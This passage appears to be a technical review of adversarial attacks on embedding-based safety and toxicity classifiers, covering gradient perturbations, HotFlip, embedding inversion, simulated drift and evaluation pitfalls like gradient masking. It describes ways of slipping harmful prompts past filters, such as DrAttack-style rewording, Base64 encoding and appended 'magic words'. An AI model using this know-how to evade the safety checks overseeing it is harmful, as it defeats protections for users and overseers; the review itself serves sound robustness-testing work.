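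In one of their two published examples, they replaced "researchers" with the fragment "advoc" throughout a human-written article. Grover's rating changed from 83% likely to be human-written to 62% likely to be machine-written. In the other, they replaced "first" with "Winchester" in a machine-written article, which then described "the Winchester U.S. factory in Cuba". Grover's rating changed from 81% likely to be machine-written to 66% likely to be human-written.

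Swapping random words for synonyms did not change Grover's classifications, so the gradient probably helped find words that mattered. But Ji and colleagues used only a few articles and reported no success rate. Both replacements also damage the text in ways any reader would notice.

An alternative is to restrict the perturbation before taking the step. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) allows a word's vector to move only in directions that lead to other real words, so the largest movement can be read as a word substitution. In one example, changing "this" to "that" switched a review's predicted sentiment from negative to positive without altering the review's meaning. However, the restriction excludes most of the directions that make FGSM strong.

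### Scoring real substitutions with the gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, avoid the trip into empty space altogether. Their method considers only changes that are possible in text and uses the gradient to estimate what each would do. If v is the current token's vector, u is a candidate's and g is the gradient, the loss should change by about

g · (u − v)

In the example above, this gives 0.34 for replacing "door" with "Tuesday" and 0.04 for replacing it with "gate". An attacker who doesn't care about meaning picks "Tuesday", but one limited to words of similar meaning is left with "gate", which barely raises the loss.

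Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly applied the method to single characters. They scored every possible substitution with one pass through the model and one gradient computation, then used a search to combine the best ones. They attacked a classifier that reads news stories character by character and sorts them into four categories. The attack could change at most 10% of the characters, and it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, even when the classifier had to be at least 90% confident in its wrong answer. When they required only 50% confidence, the attack changed about 4% of the characters on average.

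The changes hardly affected people. Paid volunteers who sorted the same stories had a median accuracy of 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered versions.

The attack succeeded much less often with whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier of film reviews, accepting a swap only if the two words had a cosine similarity above 0.8 and were the same part of speech. They also excluded common function words. They found just 41 successful examples with one or two swaps, or 2% of the reviews the classifier had originally got right.

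Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute part of the contrast to the embedding space. A model that reads characters computes a vector for any string, so the vector for a typo can fall almost anywhere in the space. They found that changing a single character often made a word's vector more similar to the vectors of unrelated words. A word-level model has vectors only for the words in its dictionary. Many current encoders split a misspelt word into smaller known pieces, so they may share some of the character-level model's weakness.

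### Decoding a perturbed code

An autoencoder makes up for the missing inverse by learning a decoder that maps embeddings back to text. The decoder produces text for every vector, including vectors that no text would have produced. The text decoded from a perturbed embedding may not mean the same as the original.

Sooksatra and colleagues trained a BERT encoder and a decoder together on news stories from AG News, which Ebrahimi and colleagues also used. They also trained a small classifier on the encoder's output, to keep stories of the same category close together. They attacked a separate classifier, which was 90% accurate on unaltered stories.

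An attack counted as successful only if the classifier put the decoded story in the right category before the signed step and in a wrong one after it. Summed over all the wrong categories, the success rate was about 15% for world news, 25% for business, 28% for sport and 33% for science and technology. These rates are much lower than those in *HotFlip*, but they apply to texts and not just vectors, because the classifier was run on the decoder's output.

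The results from Sooksatra and colleagues are weak evidence that an attacker could keep a message's meaning. They required the decoded text to stay in the original's category, which is a much lower standard than keeping its meaning. The decoder could change a story's subject before any perturbation, as it did with the Olympic cyclists. The perturbed versions often differed from the decoded ones only in the last few words, and some of those words make little sense. One story about Google's share price ends "as it priced its online rental market". No human raters checked whether the meaning survived.

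This experiment can count a news story as a success even if its subject has changed, but a request for harmful help is useless to the sender unless it stays on subject. This route wouldn't pose much of a threat to a safety filter until an autoencoder could accurately reproduce specific instructions or questions, and the one in this study didn't come close.

### Inverting a sentence embedding

Embedding inversion is the attempt to recover a text from its sentence embedding. Researchers study it mainly as a privacy threat, because companies often store embeddings on the assumption that nobody can read them. Morris and colleagues showed that this assumption is unsafe for short texts.

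The Vec2Text method uses a language model to guess a text from the target embedding, then embeds the guess with the same encoder. A second model receives the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a corrected text. This cycle of embedding and correction repeats up to 50 times. Vec2Text needs no gradients from the encoder, only the ability to submit texts and see their embeddings.

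Vec2Text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an open encoder. With a single guess and no corrections, it recovered almost none. Longer texts were harder to recover. It exactly recovered 8% of passages that averaged 81 tokens and were embedded with an OpenAI encoder.

More recent work has extended the method to newer encoders and reduced what an attacker needs. Elaasar and Lopes trained Vec2Text on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. It recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring capitalisation. They used only five rounds of correction and a simpler search than Morris and colleagues did, so their lower rates don't show that newer encoders are safer.

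*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two methods that need less preparation. ALGEN, from 2025, uses a small number of leaked vectors to learn a linear map from the target encoder's space to the attacker's. Zero2Text, from 2026, needs no leaked vectors. A language model proposes sentences, and the method learns how to score them while it queries the encoder. A 2024 study cited in *ctELM* (2026) also recovered text from the vectors BERT computes for individual tokens.

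All of these results concern embeddings of real text. The best evidence on perturbed vectors comes from a defence that Morris and colleagues tested. They added random Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the GTR-base embeddings. They then used BLEU to measure how well Vec2Text recovered the text, and NDCG@10, a ranking score with a maximum of 1, to measure how well a search engine still found the right documents. The lengths in the table are the typical straight-line lengths of the noise in 768 coordinates.

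| Noise per coordinate | Length of the noise | BLEU of recovered text | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80.4 | 0.302 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 72.3 | 0.302 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 10.3 | 0.296 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

At a noise level of 0.01, the search engine worked almost as well as before, but the recovered text had little in common with the original. A signed step with ε = 0.01 has the same length as this noise, 0.28. If it affects Vec2Text in the same way, Vec2Text would fail to turn the perturbed vector into a coherent version of the message. Customers who send their own vectors, however, could probably move an embedding this far and still get the right documents, although a signed step is not random and could affect retrieval more.

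Morris and colleagues warned that an inverter trained on noisy vectors might do better. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built one in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*. They trained a small network on noisy vectors alone to remove the noise before inversion. On GTR-base with noise of 0.01, a version of Vec2Text trained on noisy vectors reached a BLEU score of 19. The denoiser raised this to 49, compared with 63 for clean embeddings. On a set of toxic prompts unseen in training, the score rose from 21 to 72, compared with 81 for clean embeddings.

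This is bad for privacy, but it doesn't obviously help someone evade a filter. The denoiser moves a vector back towards the region where the embeddings of real texts lie, and the inverter then recovers the original text. An attacker needs a text that keeps the effect of the perturbation. If the denoiser removed a signed step in the same way, the attacker would get back the message that the filter had blocked, just as a perturbed embedding of "door" maps back to "door".

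Wang and colleagues also tested ZSInvert, which searches for tokens whose joint embedding is as close as possible to the target. On an encoder called GTE-base, the texts it found had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the embedding of the original text, but a BLEU score of only 1, so quite different words can produce a vector near a chosen one. The embedding gap therefore protects less than the empty space suggests, since an evasive text need only land on the right side of the boundary. However, Wang and colleagues describe ZSInvert's texts as often less readable, and a low BLEU score doesn't show whether they keep the original meaning. A similarity of 0.96 also leaves an angle of about 15°, nearly as large as the rotation from a signed step of 0.01, so the search could miss the target by about as much as the perturbation moved the vector.

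### Changing the text without a target vector

An attacker who can edit text can lower a classifier's score without reproducing a particular vector. Many attackers try small edits, keep those that lower the score, and reject those that seem to change the meaning. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, write that such attacks often succeed more than 90% of the time against modern language classifiers. This is far above the 2% that Ebrahimi and colleagues found for word replacements, probably because later attacks can change more words and use better methods for choosing replacements.

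Tuck and Verma studied how these edits affect embeddings. They attacked classifiers of news stories, film reviews and business reviews with two methods that replace words and one that alters characters. They then masked one word at a time in each text and measured how far its sentence embedding moved. The embeddings of attacked texts moved 1.89 times as far on average as those of ordinary texts. The ratio was almost the same when they picked the masked words at random, so the instability seems to affect the whole text and not just the altered words.

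A detector trained on this signal was more than 85% accurate in most tests, but only 75.5% accurate in the hardest one. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, dropped from 0.94 to 0.65 when it was trained on character edits and tested on one of the word-replacement attacks.

These results show that text can fool classifiers even without a way to turn a vector back into text. They don't measure how often safety filters would fail. The classifiers tested were whole language models trained to classify topic and sentiment, not small classifiers on a frozen encoder. Automatic similarity checks are also weak evidence that a harmful request would keep its details.

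### What an attack on vectors says about an attack by text

A test that perturbs embeddings gives a direct measure of the risk from attackers who can submit vectors, because they can carry out the same perturbation. The test can overestimate or underestimate the risk from attackers who can submit only text.

Testing a filter with signed steps can exaggerate the danger, because much of each step may be in directions that no rewording can produce. Wang and colleagues estimated that clean embeddings vary in about 48 independent directions around a typical point, in a space with 768 coordinates. If a signed step were random with respect to those directions, only √(48/768) of its length, or a quarter, would lie along them. The real share is probably larger, because a classifier learns its weights from real texts and so tends to rely on directions in which texts differ. Still, a filter that fails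 at ε = 0.01 could withstand every rewording that moves the embedding the same distance.

The test can also understate the danger, because rewording often moves an embedding further than the budget allows. More than 60% of the variants that Casadio and colleagues generated fell outside even their larger cubes. Verification tools can sometimes prove that a classifier gives the right answer at every point inside such a cube, but the classifier could still fail on a typo whose embedding falls outside it.

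*HotFlip* contains one of the few direct comparisons between weakness to perturbed embeddings and weakness to changed text. Its character attack succeeded against the ordinary news classifier 98% of the time. Training the classifier on perturbed embeddings reduced this to 87%, while training it on real character changes reduced it to 69%. Only a small part of the resistance to perturbed embeddings therefore carried over to text. The comparison covers one character-level classifier from 2017, so the proportion could be quite different for a sentence encoder.

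When a classifier is linear and its encoder is public, attackers can use the gradient in a more practical way than inverting a perturbed embedding. Moving any text's embedding in the direction opposite the classifier's weight vector w lowers its score, so attackers can compare candidate rewordings by how far each one moves in that direction. How much they gain depends on how far a harmful request can move that way without changing its meaning. Testers can measure this by embedding rewordings that people have judged to keep the meaning, and comparing the drop in the logit with the drop from a signed step of the same length.

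## How far do safety classifiers fail when their embeddings are perturbed?

Researchers have tested safety classifiers with random noise, gradient-based perturbations and edited text. Random noise simulates accidental changes, such as an encoder update that shifts every embedding. If such noise makes a linear classifier misclassify an input, a worst-case vector of the same length will too, but the worst-case vector may also cause errors that random noise does not.

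### Perturbations chosen by gradient

Few published tests apply FGSM or PGD to the embeddings of safety classifiers. None seems to cover the simplest case, an FGSM step on the frozen sentence embedding that a small toxicity or jailbreak classifier takes as input. *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1* uses FGSM only to train its hate-speech classifier, and Sooksatra and colleagues attacked a classifier of news stories.

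*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) comes closest to answering this question. Furniturewala and Zubiaga fine-tuned two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, as toxicity classifiers. They trained one version of each on Jigsaw, a collection of comments by Wikipedia users, and the other on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. They then tested each classifier on 7,400 texts. In each of ten rounds per text, the attack ran PGD on the token embeddings under an L∞ budget and replaced the perturbed vectors with real tokens.

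| Classifier | Texts | Accuracy before | Successful attacks | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Jigsaw | 95% | 5,026 (67.9%) | 27% |
| RoBERTa | Jigsaw | 94% | 2,415 (32.6%) | 62% |
| BERT | ToxiGen | 82% | 5,116 (69.1%) | 13% |
| RoBERTa | ToxiGen | 86% | 4,496 (60.8%) | 25% |

Furniturewala and Zubiaga write that the attack reduces all four classifiers to near-zero accuracy, but they calculated that accuracy only on the texts where the attack succeeded. The last column shows the original accuracy minus the success rate, which assumes that the classifier had correctly labeled every text on which the attack succeeded. By that measure, accuracy falls severely for three classifiers and moderately for the fourth.

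The success rates also combine toxic comments that the classifier missed with harmless ones that it wrongly flagged. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments were toxic, so at least 4,443 of BERT's 5,026 errors (88%) were harmless comments flagged as toxic. For RoBERTa the share is at least 76%. These errors don't help anyone get toxic comments past a filter. ToxiGen is more informative because about half of its statements were toxic. Furniturewala and Zubiaga put the toxic share of RoBERTa's pool at about 45%. If that refers to the successful attacks, about 2,000 of some 3,700 toxic statements got past the classifier.

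It is unclear how many of those statements kept their meaning. In one published example, the attack replaced "observations" with "terms" in an insult, and the result was still an insult. Furniturewala and Zubiaga call the substitutions imperceptible, but they support this with a few examples rather than readers' ratings.

They also looked for the part of each model that the attack exploits. Switching off one of RoBERTa's 144 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, corrected 70% of the successful attacks on Jigsaw. But that head mainly detects toxicity, so the classifier calls more texts harmless without it. That change alone would correct many of the successful attacks, since most of them had made harmless comments look toxic. Switching off two heads lowered accuracy by less than 2 points when 10% of the texts were toxic, but by 37 points when 90% were.

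The attack also succeeded 80.5% of the time on ToxiGen against the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 2. Texts altered to fool the smaller classifiers fooled Llama Guard 2 at most 15% of the time, so an attacker without access to its gradients would have done much worse with this method.

All these classifiers are whole language models, and Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked them through the models' token embeddings. The results show that a gradient-guided attack on a safety classifier can produce real tokens, but they don't measure how large a perturbation a logistic regression on a frozen sentence embedding would tolerate.

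*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) describes attacks optimised to evade probes on a language model's activations. Ordinary jailbreaks were much less successful. Logistic regression and small neural network probes on Llama-3-8B usually caught at least 90% of them while flagging 1% of harmless texts.

### Random drift

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tried to estimate how much an encoder update degrades an unchanged classifier. They conclude that changing the direction of the embeddings by about 1° makes a toxicity classifier no better than chance.

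Sahoo and colleagues took 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, from Civil Comments, a collection of about 1.8 million news-site comments rated for toxicity by paid volunteers. They kept 2,000 for testing. They embedded the comments with two open Qwen models, a base model with 0.6 billion parameters and an instruction-tuned one with 4 billion. For each comment, they scaled the last token's vector to length 1. They then standardised each coordinate by its mean and spread and trained a logistic regression. Its ROC-AUC on unperturbed embeddings was between 0.85 and 0.90.

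Sahoo and colleagues did not update either model. They simulated updates by perturbing the test embeddings in three ways, each with a magnitude σ, and then scaling the result back to length 1:

- Gaussian drift adds a separate random number with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of every embedding.
- Directional drift adds the same vector, σv, to every embedding, where v is a random vector of length 1.
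- Subspace drift turns every embedding with the matrix cos θ · I + sin θ · Q, where θ is σ × 90°, I leaves a vector unchanged and Q is a random rotation.

All three are random with respect to the classifier. No gradient enters into them, so the experiment is not an FGSM test.

Sahoo and colleagues report that ROC-AUC falls by less than 5% while σ is below 0.01. At σ = 0.028 it is 0.4975, no better than guessing, and it stays between 0.50 and 0.52 as σ rises to 0.10. At the largest magnitudes, it is between about 0.46 and 0.52 for all three kinds of drift. They take the similar results as evidence of a fundamental weakness that doesn't depend on the kind of perturbation.

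But the same σ produces very different changes under the three formulas. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates has a length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6. The noise is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about 31°. The stated 1° is correct only for directional drift.

| Simulated drift | Turn at σ = 0.02 | Turn at σ = 0.15 | Effect on a linear score |
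|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 31° | 77° | adds a different random amount for each text |
| Directional | 1.1° | 8.5° | adds almost the same amount for every text |
| Subspace | 1.8° | 13.5° | mixes in a small part of an unrelated score |

The result for directional drift is the hardest to explain. Before rescaling, a linear classifier's logit becomes

w·(x + σv) + b = (w·x + b) + σ(w·v)

The last term contains no x, so it is the same for every text. This remains true if the coordinates are standardised, although the weights and the constant change. Rescaling divides each vector by its new length, which is nearly the same for every text. The scores should therefore stay in almost the same order, and the ROC-AUC depends only on that order.

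Suppose a toxic comment has a logit of 1.5 and a harmless one a logit of −0.5. If the drift subtracts 1.6 from both, they become −0.1 and −2.1. A filter with its threshold at zero now misses the toxic comment, which lowers its accuracy, but the toxic comment still scores higher than the harmless one. Directional drift could in principle ruin a filter this way while leaving its ROC-AUC at 0.85 or 0.90. The formula doesn't imply a ROC-AUC near 0.5 at any of the magnitudes tested.

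Subspace drift should also have little effect at σ = 0.02. It adds about 3% of an unrelated linear score to the original one. This could matter if the classifier relied on directions in which the embeddings barely vary, because the unrelated score would then vary much more than the original. Otherwise, the scores should rank the texts in mostly the same order.

Gaussian drift can certainly do serious damage. Embeddings of length 1 with 896 coordinates have a typical spread of at most 0.033 per coordinate, so noise of 0.02 is at least 60% of the ordinary variation between texts. However, the damage should build up gradually. If the logits of toxic and harmless comments follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are D widths apart, and the noise in the logit is ν widths, then

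ROC-AUC = Φ(D / √(2(1 + ν²)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An initial ROC-AUC of 0.90 corresponds to D = 1.81. If noise of σ = 0.01 lowers it to 0.85, then ν is 0.73 at that magnitude and grows in proportion to σ. The formula gives a ROC-AUC of about 0.77 at σ = 0.02 and 0.71 at σ = 0.028, where the paper has 0.4975. Only at σ = 0.15 does it approach guessing, at 0.55. Near-random performance under the heaviest Gaussian noise is therefore what one would expect, but the sudden collapse between 0.01 and 0.028 is not.

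Sahoo and colleagues explain the collapse with a signal-to-noise ratio. They assume a typical logit of 1 and a weight vector of length √896, which gives noise in the logit a variance of 0.36 and makes the ratio 2.79. They state that classification falls to chance below a ratio of about 3. But noise with this variance has a standard deviation of 0.6 and reverses the sign of a logit of 1 only about 5% of the time. A classifier with 80% accuracy would lose about three percentage points.

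These checks use the paper's formulas, not its code, so they can't show where the discrepancy arises. The code may differ from the formulas, or the evaluation may have mishandled the perturbed embeddings. Sahoo and colleagues name a public code repository, and rerunning the directional test would probably be the quickest way to find out. Until someone resolves this, the paper is weak evidence that small random drift breaks a safety classifier.

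A small step chosen by gradient could still break this classifier. If the weights are roughly normally distributed, a signed step in 896 coordinates shifts the logit about 24 times as far as typical random noise of the same length. Under the assumptions above, applying a signed step with ε of about 0.001 to every toxic comment would lower the ROC-AUC to 0.5 while turning each embedding by less than 2°. If noise of σ = 0.01 lowers the ROC-AUC by less than 0.05, the necessary step is larger. The 1° figure, though implausible for random vectors, might therefore be roughly right for worst-case ones, which Sahoo and colleagues did not test.

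Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxic and harmless texts harder to separate. One measure they use is the silhouette score, which is higher when texts of the same class lie close together and far from the other class. The base model scored 0.245 and the instruction-tuned model scored 0.198. But the tuned model is also nearly seven times larger and, according to the paper, its embeddings have 1,024 coordinates instead of 896. Any of these differences could explain the lower score. Under the heaviest drift, the ROC-AUC fell by 39.2% for the base model and 41.2% for the tuned one. With 2,000 test comments and a single random seed, a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

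The size of the drift in real updates remains unknown, and Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that whether their simulation resembles it is an open question. *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, a related study of real weight changes, gives some reason for concern. It found that fine-tuning Granite Guardian, a guard model, on entirely harmless data reduced its refusal rate from 85% to 0%. However, the fine-tuning changed the guard itself, not an encoder beneath a fixed classifier.

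When an encoder is updated, the operator has both versions and can measure the effect on the classifier instead of simulating it. The operator can embed the same labelled texts with each version and run the old classifier on both sets. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier with every update and keeping a labelled test set for the purpose. This advice is sensible whatever caused their results.

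### Errors made with high confidence

Sahoo and colleagues' other main finding is that the classifier often remains confident when it is wrong. Under drift, accuracy fell to 51.7%, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator who watched only average confidence would notice little. They report that the classifier made 72% of its errors with high confidence, meaning that it gave its chosen answer a probability above 0.8.

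The mechanism is plausible because a logistic regression's confidence depends on how far the logit is from zero, even when the prediction is wrong. For example, suppose a toxic comment has a logit of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the logit pushes it below zero about a quarter of the time. In about half of those cases, the logit falls below −1.39, and the classifier is more than 80% confident that the comment is harmless.

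With Sahoo and colleagues' estimates of 1 for the logit and 0.6 for the noise, nearly all errors would lie close to the boundary, and fewer than one in a thousand would be that confident. Their estimates therefore can't explain why 72% of errors are that confident, which would require noise that is large compared with the typical logit.

Some of the figures also disagree. According to the text, 38.4% of all test comments were confident errors. If 48.3% of the comments were misclassified, confident errors made up about 80% of all errors, not the reported 72%. The calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) is 1.2% without drift and 22.6% at its worst in the text, but 6.1% and 26.9% in a chart caption. Different runs may explain these discrepancies, but the exact share of confident errors is uncertain.

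Confident errors matter because some systems send only borderline cases to a more expensive check. Ahmed and colleagues recommend that Reflex-Guard decide clear cases at once and pass scores near the threshold to a person or a larger language model. An attacker who moves an embedding just past the boundary would trigger this second check. A larger perturbation would avoid it by making the classifier confidently wrong, and some reworded messages can have the same effect.

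### Edited and reworded messages

Ahmed and colleagues tested Reflex-Guard with real text instead of perturbed vectors. They used boosted trees, the most accurate of their seven classifiers, on the sentence embeddings. FGSM cannot be applied directly to these trees.

Ahmed and colleagues first tested Reflex-Guard by adding token noise to 60 harmful prompts. The noise imitated GCG suffixes, which are found using a language model's gradients and are meant to make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Reflex-Guard caught all 60 prompts at its default threshold of 0.25, with an average harm probability of 0.79. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that pooling dilutes the meaningless tokens, so the harmful request still dominates the embedding. With only 60 prompts, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. GCG suffixes also target the language model, not Reflex-Guard,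 so for Reflex-Guard they resemble random noise more than a worst-case perturbation.

This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a random 1° rotation breaks embedding-based classifiers, because adding a string of tokens almost certainly rotates a prompt's embedding by more than that. However, Ahmed and colleagues used a different encoder and classifier from Sahoo and colleagues, and they do not report the angles.

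Reflex-Guard did far worse on 60 prompts reworded in the style of DrAttack, a method that breaks up a harmful request and places the parts in a harmless-looking frame. The filter caught none of them at the default threshold and gave them an average harm probability of 0.05, so a check on borderline cases would miss such errors. Unlike the token noise, the rewording seems to have moved the embedding in a direction that affects the classifier's output.

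Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60 reworded prompts and caused no false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts, whose highest score was 0.027. But they also report a precision of 95.2% at a threshold of 0.25, which, given the size of the test set, implies that about 120 harmless prompts scored above 0.25. These results can't both be true of the same classifier and the same prompts. The scores of the reworded prompts are also inconsistent, because most supposedly lie between 0.019 and 0.023, and a threshold of 0.03 would miss those.

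The preprint appears unfinished, with placeholder text where the author biographies should be. The finding that the classifier fails completely at the default threshold is probably more reliable than the finding that the repair works, because it agrees with both sets of reported scores. It is unknown how many false alarms the lower threshold causes. There may be more on real traffic, since all the harmless prompts in training and testing came from a single collection, which the classifier may have partly learned to recognise.

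A third test used 100 harmful prompts in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Reflex-Guard caught all of them when it decoded the text first, but only 7% when it did not. The weakness is in the encoder, which doesn't capture the meaning of Base64 text.

Ahmed and colleagues did not test attackers who know the encoder or the classifier. *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* (2025) reports that adding certain words to the text made three kinds of classifier on frozen sentence embeddings perform close to chance, which suggests that attackers with this knowledge could do much more with text alone.

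Edited text was a problem for moderation systems before they had to screen chatbot prompts. In *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022) tested two BERT-based classifiers, an ensemble of other neural networks, a word list and Google's Perspective API. Their attack removed words one at a time to find those that mattered most to a substitute classifier, then tried replacements from a set of word embeddings. To find replacements that evade filters, they adjusted some of the embeddings using 8.5 million deleted tweets that the research classifiers had not flagged. The attack used neither the target's gradients nor its scores.

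On OLID, a set of tweets, the classifiers originally caught 54% to 69% of the offensive tweets. The attacks lowered this by 11 to 46 percentage points, depending on the target, the substitute and the method of choosing words. On a second set, SOLID, the classifiers had caught 82% to 99%, and every attack lowered the rate by at least 33 points. When the substitute and the target were the same classifier, the rate fell close to zero.

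Rusert and colleagues also asked people to read 50 of the altered tweets from SOLID. A majority of readers found 70% of them easy to read, compared with 74% of the originals. They judged that 62% kept the same meaning and 34% kept part of it. The fall in detection therefore somewhat overstates the attack's success, because some of the altered tweets no longer conveyed their original meaning.

A simpler attack replaced characters with similar-looking ones from other alphabets. On OLID it lowered detection by 37 points on average, but converting the characters back before classification reduced the drop to 7 points. This preprocessing works when the change is reversible, as it was for Base64, but Rusert and colleagues argue that it can't undo word replacements.

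*HateBench* (2025) found that detectors still had limited resistance to hate speech that was written by language models and then edited to evade detection. Replacing words was more effective than changing characters or whole sentences. In a small sample that excluded paraphrases, 71% to 100% of the edited texts remained hateful towards the same group, depending on the attack. Most attacks needed more than 100 queries per text, so a service could slow them by limiting repeated queries.

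Larger safety models can also do badly on unfamiliar text, even without a computed perturbation. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into the training data. If so, scores on published attacks may overstate a filter's resistance to new wording, whether the filter uses a large language model or a small classifier on an embedding.

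## Is surviving a gradient-sign test enough to call a classifier robust?

FGSM tests only one perturbed vector per text, so a classifier that gets it right may still misclassify another within the same perturbation limit. The test is conclusive for a linear classifier on embeddings that are not rescaled, but for most other classifiers it gives only an upper bound on accuracy under attack.

### One full step against several small ones

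FGSM measures the slope of the loss at the original vector and relies on it all the way to the edge of the budget. This goes wrong if the loss curves. Suppose that only one coordinate of an embedding matters, that t is the distance a step has moved it, and that the logit of a harmful text is

z(t) = 125(t − 0.08)² − 0.1

The filter blocks the text if the logit is zero or more, and the budget is ε = 0.2. The logit starts at 0.7 with a slope of −20, reaches its lowest point at t = 0.08, and then climbs again. A straight line with the starting slope would miss this turn and reach −3.3 at the edge of the budget, which makes the full step look like an easy success. PGD with steps of 0.04 recomputes the slope after each step and stops at the lowest point.

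| Point | t | Slope of the logit | Logit | Loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −20 | 0.7 | 0.40 | block |
| PGD, one step | 0.04 | −10 | 0.1 | 0.64 | block |
| PGD, two steps | 0.08 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.74 | pass |
| FGSM | 0.20 | +30 | 1.7 | 0.17 | block |

A tester who ran only FGSM would record this text as robust, and the classifier would look more confident than before. An FGSM step of 0.08 would have found the error. Testers can therefore improve the test with little extra compute by trying several step sizes up to the budget, since a smaller perturbation is always allowed.

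In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) measured how much this can matter. They trained a small convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.63% accuracy, and attacked it with both methods.

| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 9.5 |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 27.7 |
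| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 21.9 |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 1.3 |

FGSM and PGD give similar results at small perturbation budgets, where the loss is nearly linear, and at very large ones, where almost any attack succeeds. In between, FGSM makes the network look much more robust than it is. At ε = 0.15, the network correctly classifies nearly twice as many digits under FGSM as under PGD.

The PGD accuracies are upper limits too. Hummel and colleagues took 20 steps of 0.01 from a random starting point, so no pixel could move more than 0.20 from where it started, although the allowed range at ε = 0.15 is 0.30 wide. They repeated the attack from five random starts and got accuracies between 32.36% and 32.54%, so the average is stable. If they had counted a digit as misclassified whenever any of the five runs succeeded, the accuracy could only have been the same or lower.

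Hummel and colleagues also tested a spam filter for text messages, and none of their edits made it accept a spam message it had caught before the edit. They conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on whether the input is an image or text. Their experiments can't support this, because they attacked the digit images with gradients but the messages with a fixed sequence of character swaps, extra spaces and a friendly closing phrase. They did not choose the edits to fool the filter, and they examined only a few messages.

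### When one step is enough

Extra gradient steps don't strengthen the attack on a linear classifier, because a single signed step already reaches the worst point within the L∞ budget. The logit there is z − ε‖w‖₁, as derived earlier.

One can therefore calculate such a classifier's robustness without running an attack. A harmful text stays blocked at every point within the budget exactly when its logit exceeds the threshold by at least ε‖w‖₁. In the four-coordinate example, ‖w‖₁ is 4 and the threshold is zero. Text A, with a logit of 0.5, stays blocked up to ε = 0.125, and text B, with a logit of 1.5, up to ε = 0.375. The formula also helps check testing code. If FGSM lowers the logit by any amount other than ε‖w‖₁, or PGD lowers it by more than that, the code has a bug.

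Rescaling the embedding to length 1 makes the result inexact, as text B showed. For rescaled embeddings, the exact measure is the angle to the boundary, which was 13° for text A and 46° for text B.

A neural network on top of the embedding has a curved loss, so FGSM can miss its errors, as it did with the digits. FGSM can also miss the errors of a logistic regression if the tester perturbs the token embeddings, because the gradient then runs through every layer of the encoder. For the same filter, FGSM can therefore be an exact test at the sentence embedding and a weak one at the token embeddings.

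### Gradients that give no useful direction

More gradient steps don't help an attack if the gradient is useless. This problem is called gradient masking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that it can stop an attack without reducing the number of perturbations that would fool the model. Gradient masking was common among early defences for images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven depended on it. Its attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

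Very high confidence can mask an embedding-based classifier's gradient. In exact arithmetic, the gradient for a harmful text, (p − 1) · w, keeps the same signs however close p is to 1. In single precision, however, p rounds to exactly 1 once the logit exceeds about 17. The gradient and its sign are then zero, so FGSM returns the embedding unchanged.

Multiplying the weights and the constant in the four-coordinate example by 100 leaves the boundary where it was, so with a threshold of zero the new classifier makes the same decision on every vector. Text A's logit rises from 0.5 to 50, and FGSM no longer moves it at all. Yet the signed step of 0.2 that fooled the original classifier also fools this one, because it lowers the logit by 80, to −30.

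*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports the same problem in a published image classifier. Almost every coordinate of its gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the classifier's decisions, made the attack far more effective. For a classifier with a single logit, an even simpler remedy is to take the gradient of the logit instead of the loss.

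Decision trees are a harder case because they have no useful gradient to recover. FGSM would leave the embedding unchanged, so a forest like NVIDIA's or the boosted trees in Reflex-Guard would appear perfectly robust at any ε, even if lowering one coordinate by 0.005 would change the decision.

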